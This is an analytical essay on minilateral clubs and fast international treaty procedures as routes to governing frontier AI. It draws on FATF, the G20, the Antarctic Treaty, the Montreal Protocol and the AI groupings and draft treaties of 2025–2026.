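A government that has time to consult others on an AI decision could go to all 193 members of the UN or only to the few governments whose cooperation it needs. Diplomats call the second approach minilateralism. The small group of states that results, sometimes joined by companies, is a minilateral club, and it sets rules outside the universal bodies. The Venezuelan writer Moisés Naím popularised the idea in a 2009 essay. He wanted negotiators to gather the smallest number of countries that could make a real difference to a problem, which for climate change meant the 20 largest polluters.

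### Why small groups decide faster

Ten governments form 45 pairs and 193 governments form 18,528, and any pair may have a dispute to settle before the group can agree. Unanimity also gets harder as the group grows. If each state has a 2% chance of refusing a proposal, a group of ten agrees unanimously 82% of the time, but a group of 193 does so only 2% of the time. This assumes states decide independently, which is too pessimistic because small states often follow their allies.

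A former G20 sherpa (a leader's personal negotiator for summits) argues in IPS Journal that governments move quickly when they want to. One example is the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries created after the 1970s price shock. But the sherpa warns that a small group needs the right people. The Basel Committee, where officials agree on bank rules, works because its members have roughly the same job at home. Few countries have an AI ministry, and the existing ones can't investigate or punish companies.

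Small groups can also be slow. European governments in a "coalition of the willing" have spent almost two years discussing how to protect Ukraine after the war but have yet to put their security plans into effect, according to the Greek news site Enikos, which summarized a Politico report.

### A treaty binds only its parties

A small club of states can decide faster than all states together, but its decisions have less legal force over outsiders. Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for an outside state without that state's consent. An outside state must expressly accept any obligation in writing. If ten states agreed to ban the publication of dangerous model weights, an eleventh could still allow it without breaking their treaty.

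A treaty rule can become custom, and so bind states that never joined the treaty, if states generally follow it because they believe the law requires it. But judges are slow to find that this has happened. In the 1960s Denmark and the Netherlands argued that a rule in a 1958 convention had become custom and should decide how they divided the North Sea bed with West Germany, which had signed the convention but never ratified it. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 1969, by eleven votes to six.

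A club can't impose legal duties on outsiders, but its members may often refuse them loans, trade or technology. Many clubs get what they want from outsiders this way.

### Blacklists and the Financial Action Task Force

The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. It had 16 members, and by the following April it had written 40 recommendations. These aren't a treaty, yet about 200 countries and territories have now promised to follow them. The pressure on a country works in steps:

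1. FATF's 40 members, two of which are regional organisations, agree on standards for banks, police and courts.
2. Officials from other countries assess how well each country meets the standards. Regional bodies run most of the assessments of non-members.
3. A country that does badly usually gets a year to improve.
4. If it doesn't improve enough, FATF puts it on a public "grey list" with a plan of reforms. The worst cases go on a blacklist, and FATF calls on all countries to take extra precautions against them.
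5. Foreign banks check the country's customers more closely or drop them.
6. The government makes the reforms to get off the list.

FATF doesn't ask banks to avoid grey-listed countries, but investors react anyway. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average. Mauritius, which is not a FATF member, went on the list in February 2020, made the reforms FATF required and came off in October 2021.

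FATF can partly defend this by pointing out that it lists its own members too, including Türkiye in 2021 and South Africa in 2023. But a poor country outside the club had no vote on the standards and may lack the staff to meet them. FATF partly accepted this criticism in 2024, when it decided to focus its listing reviews on richer countries and those with large financial sectors, and to give the poorest countries more time.

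A club on AI could publish a similar list of countries that let developers release dangerous models without testing them. Insurers, cloud companies and hospitals would probably take notice. But FATF published its first blacklist in 2000, eleven years after it was founded. A list can pressure outsiders within weeks only if members have already agreed on the tests.

### The G20 after the crash of 2008

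Finance ministers from the G20, a group of large economies, had been meeting since 1999, so the group already had a membership when the American bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008. Its leaders met in Washington two months later and in London on 2 April 2009, where they announced a $1.1 trillion package that included tripling the IMF's lending resources to $750 billion.

The G20 had no treaty, no staff and no legal powers. Its leaders worked through bodies in which their governments had the most influence, such as the IMF and the Basel Committee. The Basel Committee's later banking rules spread to many countries that had no seat on it. The leaders could also put direct pressure on outsiders. On the day of the London summit, the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, published a list of places that had not promised to share tax information. The four it ranked worst, Costa Rica,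 Malaysia, the Philippines and Uruguay, all made the promise within five days. Hong Kong and Macau stayed off the list after China, a G20 member, objected.

Changing the members' own privileges took much longer. In 2010 the G20 agreed to give emerging economies more votes in the IMF, but the US Congress delayed its approval and the change took effect only in January 2016.

When Jonas Gahr Støre was Norway's foreign minister, he called the G20 one of the greatest setbacks since the Second World War. Norway had lent the IMF billions but had no seat in the group. Støre compared the G20 to the Congress of Vienna, where the great powers redrew the map of Europe after defeating Napoleon. He is now prime minister, and in September he helped launch an appeal on AI that any country may join.

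The G20 had a good case for deciding without most states in the autumn of 2008, when banks were failing every week and no universal body was ready to act. Its case was weaker by 2010, when the panic had passed but the G20 was still making rules for non-members. The group has since opened a little. Singapore organised about 30 smaller states to demand consultation and has attended most summits as a guest, and the African Union became a full member in 2023.

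### Malaysia's challenge to the Antarctic Treaty

Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. It bans military activity on the continent and freezes all territorial claims. Any UN member may join, but apart from the original twelve, only states that do substantial scientific research there get a vote. In practice this means paying for a base or regular expeditions, which most countries can't afford.

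In 1982 the voting members of the Antarctic Treaty began negotiating rules for mining. That September Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, told the UN General Assembly that Antarctica belonged to the whole international community and that a select group had no right to manage it alone. Malaysia and Antigua and Barbuda got the subject onto the Assembly's agenda the next year. The Assembly later passed resolutions calling on the members to stop the mining talks until every state could take part. The resolutions were not binding, and most treaty members refused to vote on them.

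The members defended the treaty as open to all and good for peace, but they also began letting non-voting parties attend their meetings. They gave votes to India and Brazil in 1983 and to China and Uruguay in 1985, which took away several of Malaysia's most likely allies. The members finished a mining convention in 1988, but Australia and France turned against it, mainly for environmental reasons, so it never took effect. In 1991 the members agreed to ban mining. Malaysia joined the treaty in 2011, 29 years after Mahathir's speech.

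Outsiders without legal power can therefore get a club to open up, but it may take years. The members may also admit only the strongest critics. An AI club could do this by giving India a seat and ignoring Malawi.

### Eckersley's three kinds of seat

The political theorist Robyn Eckersley looked for a way to keep the speed of a small group without this unfairness. In a 2012 article on the deadlocked climate talks, she objected to leaving the problem to the big emitters, because they would be judging their own case and would tend to agree on whatever was cheap for them. She proposed "inclusive minilateralism", a small council with seats for the states most capable of acting, those most responsible for the problem and those most vulnerable to it. The council would work within the UN climate convention and report to all its parties.

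The United States and China have most of the frontier AI companies, so the states most responsible for the danger are nearly the same as those most able to reduce it. Seats for the most vulnerable states would therefore make the biggest difference. Low-lying island states are obvious candidates in climate talks, but it is harder to say which countries are most vulnerable to AI, because attackers can reach hospitals anywhere. The best candidates seem to be countries with weak computer defences and no technology company of their own, and regional bodies such as the African Union could choose among them.

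Eckersley's council would let the vulnerable take part, but it has no way to make capable states attend. If the United States refused its seat, the council would hear from all the others but not from a government that could stop OpenAI.

### Nordhaus's penalties

A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but gets only a small part of the benefit, so each would rather others made the cuts. In a 2015 article, the economist William Nordhaus proposed "climate clubs" to address this problem. Members would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model of 15 regions, only coalitions making minimal cuts were stable without penalties, but small trade penalties made a large coalition with deep cuts possible.

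In a simplified form, a country joins if

P > C − B

where C is what it costs the country to follow the club's rules, B is what the country gains from its own effort, and P is what the penalty would cost it. Suppose C is 1% of national income and B is 0.2%, so the country joins if the penalty would cost it more than 0.8%. Suppose also that the tariff is 3% and the exporting country bears all of it. A small country whose exports to the members equal half its income would lose 1.5%, so it joins. A large one whose exports to them equal a tenth of its income would lose 0.3%, so it stays out.

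The same penalty can therefore force the country that contributed least to the problem to join, while failing to bring in the country that matters most. An AI club that withheld frontier models from non-members would have this effect, since Kenya might have to join while China could use its own models. Threatening to withhold chips from China has also become less effective, because the United States already restricts them. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a repost of an NPR report, Trump said on 20 November that he would accept selling China no chips at all, but that China would then make its own.

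Nordhaus could reply that a penalty is fair because a country that stays out benefits from protection that others provide. This is a good argument in the case of climate change, because every country emits carbon. But a country with no frontier developer adds little or nothing to the danger from frontier models, so a penalty would punish it for being weak. The exception is a country that invites developers to move there to escape the rules.

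Penalties are therefore easier to justify against states that host developers, data centres or chip factories, while Eckersley's vulnerable seats suit countries that host none of these. Combining the two proposals would remove much of the unfairness in Nordhaus's scheme, but it would not work against a state that can withstand any penalty the club can impose.

### The AI groupings of 2026

Governments announced or proposed five AI groupings over ten weeks in autumn 2026. The signatories in the table come from the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) and the State Department's announcement of the Pax Silica declaration, as reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The G20 row describes a plan.

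| Grouping | Members | Companies | Notable absentees | Duties | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish–Norwegian call, 21 September | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission (21 September) | None | US, China, Britain, France, India, Japan | Urges testing before release, shared incident reports and work towards an international institution | None; an appeal |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, announced 25 September | 2 states | None | Everyone else | Talks on risks and benefits; a line for serious incidents | Political promise |
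| Paris Declaration, 9 November | 9 states (10 November) | 9, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | US, China, Google, Meta | Common evaluation framework, disclosure of known risks, ways to shut models down | Political promise |
| Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration, 15 November | 10 states (15 November) | None | China, Taiwan, all EU countries | Protecting technology and infrastructure; five working groups proposed | Political promise |
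| Britain's G20 pact, planned for November 2027 | G20 members, if they agree | Not settled | Russia's president | Four principles | No text yet |

The Finnish–Norwegian call comes closest to Eckersley's idea. Its signatories, which include Kenya, Moldova and South Africa, ask governments to make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted testing. They also suggest an institution that would convene states when models cross capability thresholds. But they are mostly asking others to act, since few of them host a frontier company.

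### What Trump and Xi settled in Shenzhen

By contrast, the US–China pair includes the two states that could do the most and has put very little in writing. At their Washington summit in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The White House uses Trump's term for AI, "super intelligence", in the names of both. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what the two sides would have to tell each other.

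In mid-November the channel was still not working, according to VOA (2026), citing Reuters. Senior officials were mostly contacting each other directly. For comparison, Washington and Moscow signed their hotline agreement in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and had the line running ten weeks later.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The accounts of what they agreed differ:

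- The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks mentioned this, VOA reported.
- China's news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). The Chinese foreign ministry also listed human control among the subjects discussed, as RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026), a Polish report, notes.
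- Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He gave no details, and he had told the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation".

The summit produced a shared sentence about human control and a promise of further talks, which may still be worth something. A working incident channel would make war by misunderstanding less likely for everybody and require nothing from other countries, so they have little reason to object. They would have much more reason to object if the guardrails included rules on who may use powerful models.

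### Who signed in Paris and San Francisco

The list of signatories in Paris changed within a day. On 9 November the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six states and ten companies and left the list open. The Dutch list, published the next day, added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but left out the Japanese company Sakana AI. Both versions call for immediate results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management, but only the Dutch one includes verification, so it is unclear which text some of the signatories approved.

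The companies' most concrete promise is to build ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. Other promises are much looser. Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate" and follow standards that national authorities set or recognise, and everyone will explore whether a mechanism for sharing incident reports would help. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak, and Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that it sets no shared limits on risk. Bessent took part in the discussions, but his government didn't sign.

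Including companies helps because OpenAI and Anthropic can keep a promise about their own models even if the US government doesn't take part. But the shutdown promise doesn't cover Google or Meta, and a company that fears falling behind them has a reason to interpret its own promise narrowly.

Pax Silica is a club for protecting supply chains. The United States launched it in December 2025 with allies including Japan and South Korea, and ten states signed its San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. They promised to protect the materials, machines and networks behind AI from theft, illicit transfer and hostile control, but not to test models. According to a footnote, "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence for some participants, so the signatories had not agreed on a term for the technology.

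The State Department said at the launch that the group was not meant to isolate any country. China's foreign ministry responded to the new declaration by opposing closed and exclusive groupings, and *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called it an "exclusive small circle". China has an interest in making this complaint, and states are entitled to guard their factories against theft. But the complaint would be strong if the members later used their control over chips to decide which countries may have advanced AI.

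### Britain's year-long plan

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to agree on an AI pact at its Manchester summit in November 2027. His government would rather seek this agreement than pass its own AI law first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 30 November he presented four principles to a parliamentary committee: human control, openness about what the laboratories discover, independent checks on how developers manage risk, and making the most of the benefits. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) calls the plan the Manchester Compact.

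Burnham also admitted that the world could not wait until the summit, according to HeadTopics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. He had just received a letter from his government's AI Security Institute warning that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He also said that AI had helped attackers take Britain's work and pensions ministry offline the week before. Enikos reports that the detailed G20 talks will probably not start until 2027, and that some officials imagine two stages. Companies would largely police the first set of standards themselves, and a formal agreement would come later, probably against resistance from Washington, Beijing or both.

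According to Politico, Burnham hopes to follow the model of Brown's G20 after the 2008 crash, but Brown had advantages that Burnham lacks. Lehman had already collapsed, every G20 government was losing money, and the United States wanted a deal. Brown needed less than seven months to reach one. Burnham will have a year, but governments do not agree that there is an emergency. One MP from his own party also told Politico that Beijing and Washington had no idea what Britain wanted.

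The best argument for the G20 route is its membership. By the dates in the table, 29 countries had signed at least one of the Finnish–Norwegian, Paris and Pax Silica texts, and none had signed all three. Those 29 countries have about a third of the world's people, more than half of them in India. No Latin American country had signed any of the three texts. The G20 includes Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Indonesia and the African Union, along with both main AI powers.

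### When outsiders have reason to accept a club's decision

A country outside a club may have good reason to go along with a decision that doesn't bind it in law. Its reasons are strongest under the following conditions:

- The danger would reach the outsiders anyway, and no wider body could have acted in time. A club that has a year to prepare can't rely on this.
- The members follow the rule first, at their own expense, as FATF's members do when it lists one of them.
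- Some of the people most at risk had a seat while the members were still writing the rule. Sierra Leone's signature in Paris is worth less if it only endorsed a finished text.
- Any country can join with a full vote by meeting published criteria that it can afford to meet.
- Penalties fall on states that could produce the danger, not on those that only use the technology.
- The members publish their reasons, and an outsider that loses by the decision can get them to look at it again.

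No grouping in the table meets all six conditions. The Finnish–Norwegian call does best on openness, but it imposes no rule that anyone could refuse. A club with real power will find the conditions harder to meet because it has more power to give up. Even with only four weeks, its members can be the first to follow the rule, avoid penalizing countries that only use the technology, and publish their reasons, because these steps depend on their own decisions and not on a new institution. Seats and entry criteria, however, have to be in place beforehand.

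### How to recognise a club that will stay closed

Clubs often describe themselves as open, but their admission rules are better evidence of whether they are. In the Antarctic system, the voting members must agree unanimously before a newcomer gets a vote, and since 2022 they have failed to agree on Canada and Belarus. An AI club with the same rule would let any member keep out a rival's friends indefinitely. Permanent extra votes for founders are another warning sign, because new members would never gain much influence, however many joined.

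Who joins next also matters. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the Pax Silica declaration a week after the first ten countries, according to *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026). All are American allies or partners with advanced industries. If all later members are like them, outsiders can fairly conclude that the real entry requirement is friendship with Washington.

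A host can also keep members out of a club's summit by not inviting them. Trump said in November 2025 that he would not invite South Africa, a G20 member, to the 2026 summit in Miami, but he did invite Vladimir Putin. Calea Europeană's *Vladimir Putin nu va participa la summitul G20 din Marea Britanie* reports that Burnham has said Putin will not be at Manchester because of a sanction still in force. Many people will think Burnham has the better reason, since Russia invaded Ukraine. But Russians would have no leader in the room if the others agreed on a pact, and their government could truthfully say it had no part in it.

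## Making an agreement binding within weeks

Members of even a well-chosen club can change their minds unless they make their promises legally binding. None of the AI groupings of autumn 2026 created binding duties, and making a treaty the usual way takes years. States have faster ways to bind themselves, some of which have worked within weeks, but each denies someone a say, usually a parliament or a government that disagrees.

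### The ordinary path of a treaty

A treaty normally goes through four stages:

1. Negotiation: governments agree on a text and adopt it.
2. Signature: a government shows that it means to join. Signing usually creates only a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose while the government makes up its mind.
3. Ratification: the government formally accepts the treaty, usually after its parliament approves. In the United States this takes two-thirds of the Senate.
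4. Entry into force: once enough states have ratified the treaty, it binds those that have.

This path follows from state consent, the rule that a state has only the international obligations it has accepted. The last stage can go on indefinitely. States adopted a treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, but it can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. Thirty years later, nine of those ratifications are still missing.

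Ratification is slow, but it gives parliaments a vote. A high threshold for entry into force also adds delay, but it protects cautious states from being bound while their rivals are not. The simplest shortcut is to skip ratification and agree that signing is enough, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their 1963 hotline. American presidents can often do this without the Senate, but a later president can usually drop the agreement just as easily.

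### Quick negotiations in 1963 and 1986

On 15 July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow. Ten days later they initialled the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It entered into force on 10 October.

The ten days understate how long the treaty took, because the three governments had been discussing a test ban since 1958. They had failed to agree on underground tests, which are hard to tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. In August 1962 the United States and Britain had proposed a treaty that left out underground tests. The Moscow negotiators did the same and banned only tests that each side could detect from a distance. The United States and the Soviet Union continued testing underground for decades.

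More than a hundred other countries signed a text that three governments had written. Amending the treaty requires the agreement of a majority of the parties, including all three original parties. France and China refused to join.

In 1986 the Soviet authorities said nothing to other countries about the explosion at Chernobyl until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. That summer government experts met in Vienna and drafted two conventions in under four weeks, one on warning other countries of an accident and one on providing help after one. They could work from guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published in 1984 and 1985. The convention on warnings needed only three states to join, and a state could do so just by signing, so it took effect 31 days after governments adopted it. But it bound only the states that joined, and it left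 the reporting of accidents with nuclear weapons voluntary.

### Applying a treaty before it is in force

States can agree to follow a treaty before it enters into force, which lawyers call provisional application. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. On 14 September, the United States and Russia announced a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day. The convention would normally have bound Syria 30 days later, but Syria promised to apply it at once. Inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, and the last of the declared chemicals left the country the following June.

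Syria's 2013 accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention is the best example of a binding commitment made within weeks, but the Syrian government did not declare its whole chemical weapons programme. Its forces used sarin again in 2017, and the other parties suspended its voting rights in 2021. Other states had already spent years negotiating the convention, so nobody had to write a treaty in 24 days.

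Provisional application mainly reduces parliaments' say over treaties. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors, in 1994 and applied it provisionally but never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Russia challenged the order in the Dutch courts, arguing that its parliament had never agreed to the arbitration, and lost after a decade. Provisional rules can also last a long time. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

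An AI treaty could use this shortcut for simple duties, such as warning other governments of a dangerous test result. These duties would bind signatories from the day they signed, and would lapse on a set date unless parliaments had ratified the treaty.

### Counting silence as agreement

Changes to the main safety convention of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body for shipping, once needed express acceptance from two-thirds of the parties. None of the changes adopted between 1966 and 1973 got enough acceptances to take effect. A new convention in 1974 introduced tacit acceptance, under which a technical change binds every party after a deadline unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half the world's merchant tonnage, object.

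After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the IMO used tacit acceptance for a security code covering ships and ports. Governments adopted the code in December 2002, and it took effect in July 2004. Tacit acceptance is reliable but not very quick, since a change normally needs at least 18 months from adoption to entry into force. It also counts silence as acceptance, when a small ministry may have had nobody to read the text. Because tonnage counts when states object, a state such as Panama, where many foreign owners register their ships, has far more power to object than most countries of its size.

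The World Health Organization's assembly can adopt regulations that bind every member state except those that reject them by a deadline. In June 2024 it amended the International Health Regulations, partly to add a higher level of alert for pandemics. The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, the day before the deadline, claiming that they threatened national sovereignty. A few other states, including Italy, also rejected them. The amendments took effect for most members in September 2025.

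This procedure is fairer to a dissenting government, which can opt out without blocking everybody else. But if the United States or China opted out of a limit on training frontier AI, the limit would fail where it matters most and bind mostly countries with no frontier companies.

### Changing the Montreal Protocol without ratification

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties created a procedure called adjustment so that they could tighten the limits as the science improved. It lets them cut production of an already listed chemical faster or end it sooner. They must first try for consensus. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed ones. The decision then binds every party, even those that voted against it, without ratification.

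In September 2007 the parties used this procedure to speed up the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons, then common in refrigeration. The new dates became binding in May 2008. Proposals have to reach governments six months before the meeting, and a decision takes effect six months after the UN formally notifies them, so the process takes about a year. A government that can't accept the result can leave the entire treaty with a year's notice.

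The two majorities stop rich and poor countries from imposing cuts on each other. Every adjustment so far has passed by consensus, but the possibility of a vote probably discourages lone objectors. The procedure can't add new substances, so the parties needed an ordinary amendment to control a new family of gases in 2016. That amendment took more than two years to enter into force and binds only the states that ratify it.

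National courts may resist this kind of lawmaking. In 2006 a US appeals court refused to enforce a decision by the parties about methyl bromide, a pesticide. The parties' decision was not an adjustment, but the judges thought that letting an international meeting make American law after ratification would raise constitutional problems.

### Resolutions that make law for every state

The Security Council can bind all UN members without each one's consent. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it passed Resolution 1373 in a meeting that lasted minutes. All states had to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' money and report on their progress within 90 days. Earlier resolutions had mostly dealt with a particular country or conflict, whereas this one set general rules with no end date. Several of its duties came from a 1999 treaty that only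 four states had ratified, so the Council made them binding on many states that had not yet accepted them.

Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, took longer. President George W. Bush asked for it in September 2003, and the Council adopted it the following April, after a debate in which dozens of non-members spoke. Pakistan, then on the Council, objected that 15 states should not legislate for the rest, but voted in favour.

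The other 178 UN members have no vote in this procedure, and each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution that would bind it. An AI resolution could therefore pass only if the United States and China both accepted it. A resolution modeled on Resolution 1540 could still be useful, for example by obliging every state to punish groups that use AI to attack hospitals, but it could not limit OpenAI without American agreement.

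### Elapsed times compared

Each case in the table starts from the event that prompted it or from the opening of talks. The table includes the Paris climate agreement as an example of the ordinary path.

| Case | Starting event | Text agreed | Binding from | Days to agree | Days from text to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | Mandate to negotiate, 11 Dec 2011 | 12 Dec 2015 | 4 Nov 2016 | 1,462 | 328 |
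| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Moscow talks, 15 Jul 1963 | 25 Jul 1963 | 10 Oct 1963 | 10 | 77 |
| Convention on warning of nuclear accidents | Chernobyl, 26 Apr 1986 | 26 Sep 1986 | 27 Oct 1986 | 153 | 31 |
| Convention on assistance after accidents | Chernobyl, 26 Apr 1986 | 26 Sep 1986 | 26 Feb 1987 | 153 | 153 |
| Syria and chemical weapons | Sarin attack, 21 Aug 2013 | Joined 14 Sep 2013 | 14 Sep 2013 | 24 | 0 |
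| IMO security code | Attacks of 11 Sep 2001 | 12 Dec 2002 | 1 Jul 2004 | 457 | 567 |
| Health regulations | COVID-19 emergency, 30 Jan 2020 | 1 Jun 2024 | 19 Sep 2025 | 1,584 | 475 |
| Montreal adjustment | Notice of proposals, Mar 2007 | 21 Sep 2007 | 14 May 2008 | About 180 | 236 |
| Resolution 1373 | Attacks of 11 Sep 2001 | 28 Sep 2001 | 28 Sep 2001 | 17 | 0 |
| Resolution 1540 | Bush's request, 23 Sep 2003 | 28 Apr 2004 | 28 Apr 2004 | 218 | 0 |

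In the quickest cases, most of the text already existed. Moscow had the draft of 1962, Syria had the chemical weapons treaty, and the drafters of Resolution 1373 had the 1999 convention. So a government that wants a binding AI agreement within four weeks needs a draft written beforehand.

### Consenting to rules that nobody has written yet

Adjustments and tacit acceptance both rely on advance consent. A state agrees once to a procedure, which then creates duties the state never separately accepted. The American lawyer Daniel Bodansky argued in a 1999 article that this general consent gives weaker support to later decisions than people assume. A government that joins a treaty can't foresee everything its institutions will do, and the voters who elected that government may be dead by the time those institutions act. As the institutions gain power, he thought, they would need other sources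 of legitimacy, such as openness and public participation.

Poorer countries have a particular reason to be wary. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on the UN's 2024 digital agreement, said on the *Global Dispatches* podcast that some poorer countries had resisted language on AI safety. They suspected that richer states would use it to deny them the technology, and some compared it to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

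If every state must agree to a rule, a state that profits from a danger can block the rule against it, as the international law expert Nico Krisch described in *The Decay of Consent* (2014). Krisch found that states seldom respond by adopting majority voting. Instead, powerful states act through the Security Council or informal clubs, or apply their own laws abroad. Weak states keep their formal right to refuse a treaty, but the important decisions move to places where they have no vote. This is a strong argument for advance consent, because a Montreal-style vote would give Kenya more influence over AI than a letter from Lutnick does.

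In a 2005 article, the German lawyer Stefan Talmon defended the Council's power to legislate. He argued that the Council must be responding to a threat to peace, that its measures must be proportionate, and that they should reflect what states in general want. On that view, Resolution 1540 was more legitimate than Resolution 1373, because states outside the Council at least had time to comment on it.

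Bodansky and Krisch disagree less than they seem to, because much depends on how open-ended the advance consent is. A parliament that approves "whatever limits the parties later adopt" gives up a lot of control. It would give up much less by approving a limit that can move only between two stated figures, for ten years, with a right to leave, because it would know the worst case before voting.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

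The talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's direct control, are an example of states negotiating without any shortcut. A UN human rights expert raised the issue in 2013, and discussions began in Geneva the next year under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

At the December 2021 review conference, most countries wanted to open negotiations on binding rules. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for blocking negotiations. The conference settled for ten more days of discussion in 2022. The next review conference, in November 2026, ended the same way. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a treaty, and about 100 states supported binding rules, but the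 United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without saying it would be binding. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", as WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports.

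His complaint about slowness is fair, but the main problem is that the states that build the weapons don't want the rule, and a faster procedure wouldn't have changed that. Tacit acceptance lets them object, and two of the three opponents have a veto in the Security Council.

Human Rights Watch recommends leaving the consensus forum, as supporters of a ban on landmines did in the 1990s. In October 1996 Canada invited willing governments to sign a treaty by the end of the following year, and 14 months later 122 signed. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. The treaty still changed behaviour, partly by making mines disreputable, but five countries near Russia withdrew after the invasion of Ukraine. An AI treaty made this way could quickly commit its members to careful purchasing or shared testing, but it could not stop a training run in California or Beijing.

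### The draft AI treaties of 2025 and 2026

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to end in human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs, and monitor runs above 10²². Developers had already trained models with more than 10²⁴ operations in 2025, so the ban would halt work on the most advanced models.

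Much of the draft concerns speed:

- The head of the coalition's technical body could change the limits at once if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.
- The Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China, and each could veto anything.
- Amendments would take effect as soon as the Council's members agreed. Other parties could only recommend changes, which the Council could ignore.
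- If the Council called for an inspection of a suspected site, the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours.
- A government would have five days to answer a question about its compliance, half the time allowed under the chemical weapons treaty.
- A state could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips.

The 30-day limit is a good safeguard because it allows a fast decision without making it permanent. The amendment rule is much harder to defend. A small council does keep the agreement flexible, as Scher and colleagues say, but every other member would be promising to obey whatever the United States and China later agreed, and couldn't leave without surrendering equipment it might need for ordinary computing. Those members would have less protection than parties to the Montreal Protocol have.

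A second draft, published on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would share power more widely. Under its *Article III*, a conference of all parties would elect the executive council and adopt changes to the annexes on the council's recommendation. This would take longer than a deal between two governments, but the parties could combine it with emergency orders that expire.

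MIRI doesn't expect states to sign such a treaty right away. Its *Summary* (2026) of the first draft describes a slower route, in which the United States and China first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels and notify each other of large training runs. They accept binding limits only after testing ways to verify compliance. Trump and Xi are still near the start of this route, and their incident channel wasn't working in mid-November.

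Governments may accept a limit sooner if they know how it will be relaxed. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed nuclear, biological and environmental treaties and found that none set out specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. He proposes starting with a fixed period during which a new organisation works out when development would be safe. States could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

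He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began building one. MIRI's 12-month notice period would give other members more warning of a defection, but a state frightened by an outsider might break the treaty instead of waiting out the year. A state could also build its data centre first and give notice afterwards, so any notice period depends on other governments being able to see what is under construction.

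### A framework treaty with limits that move

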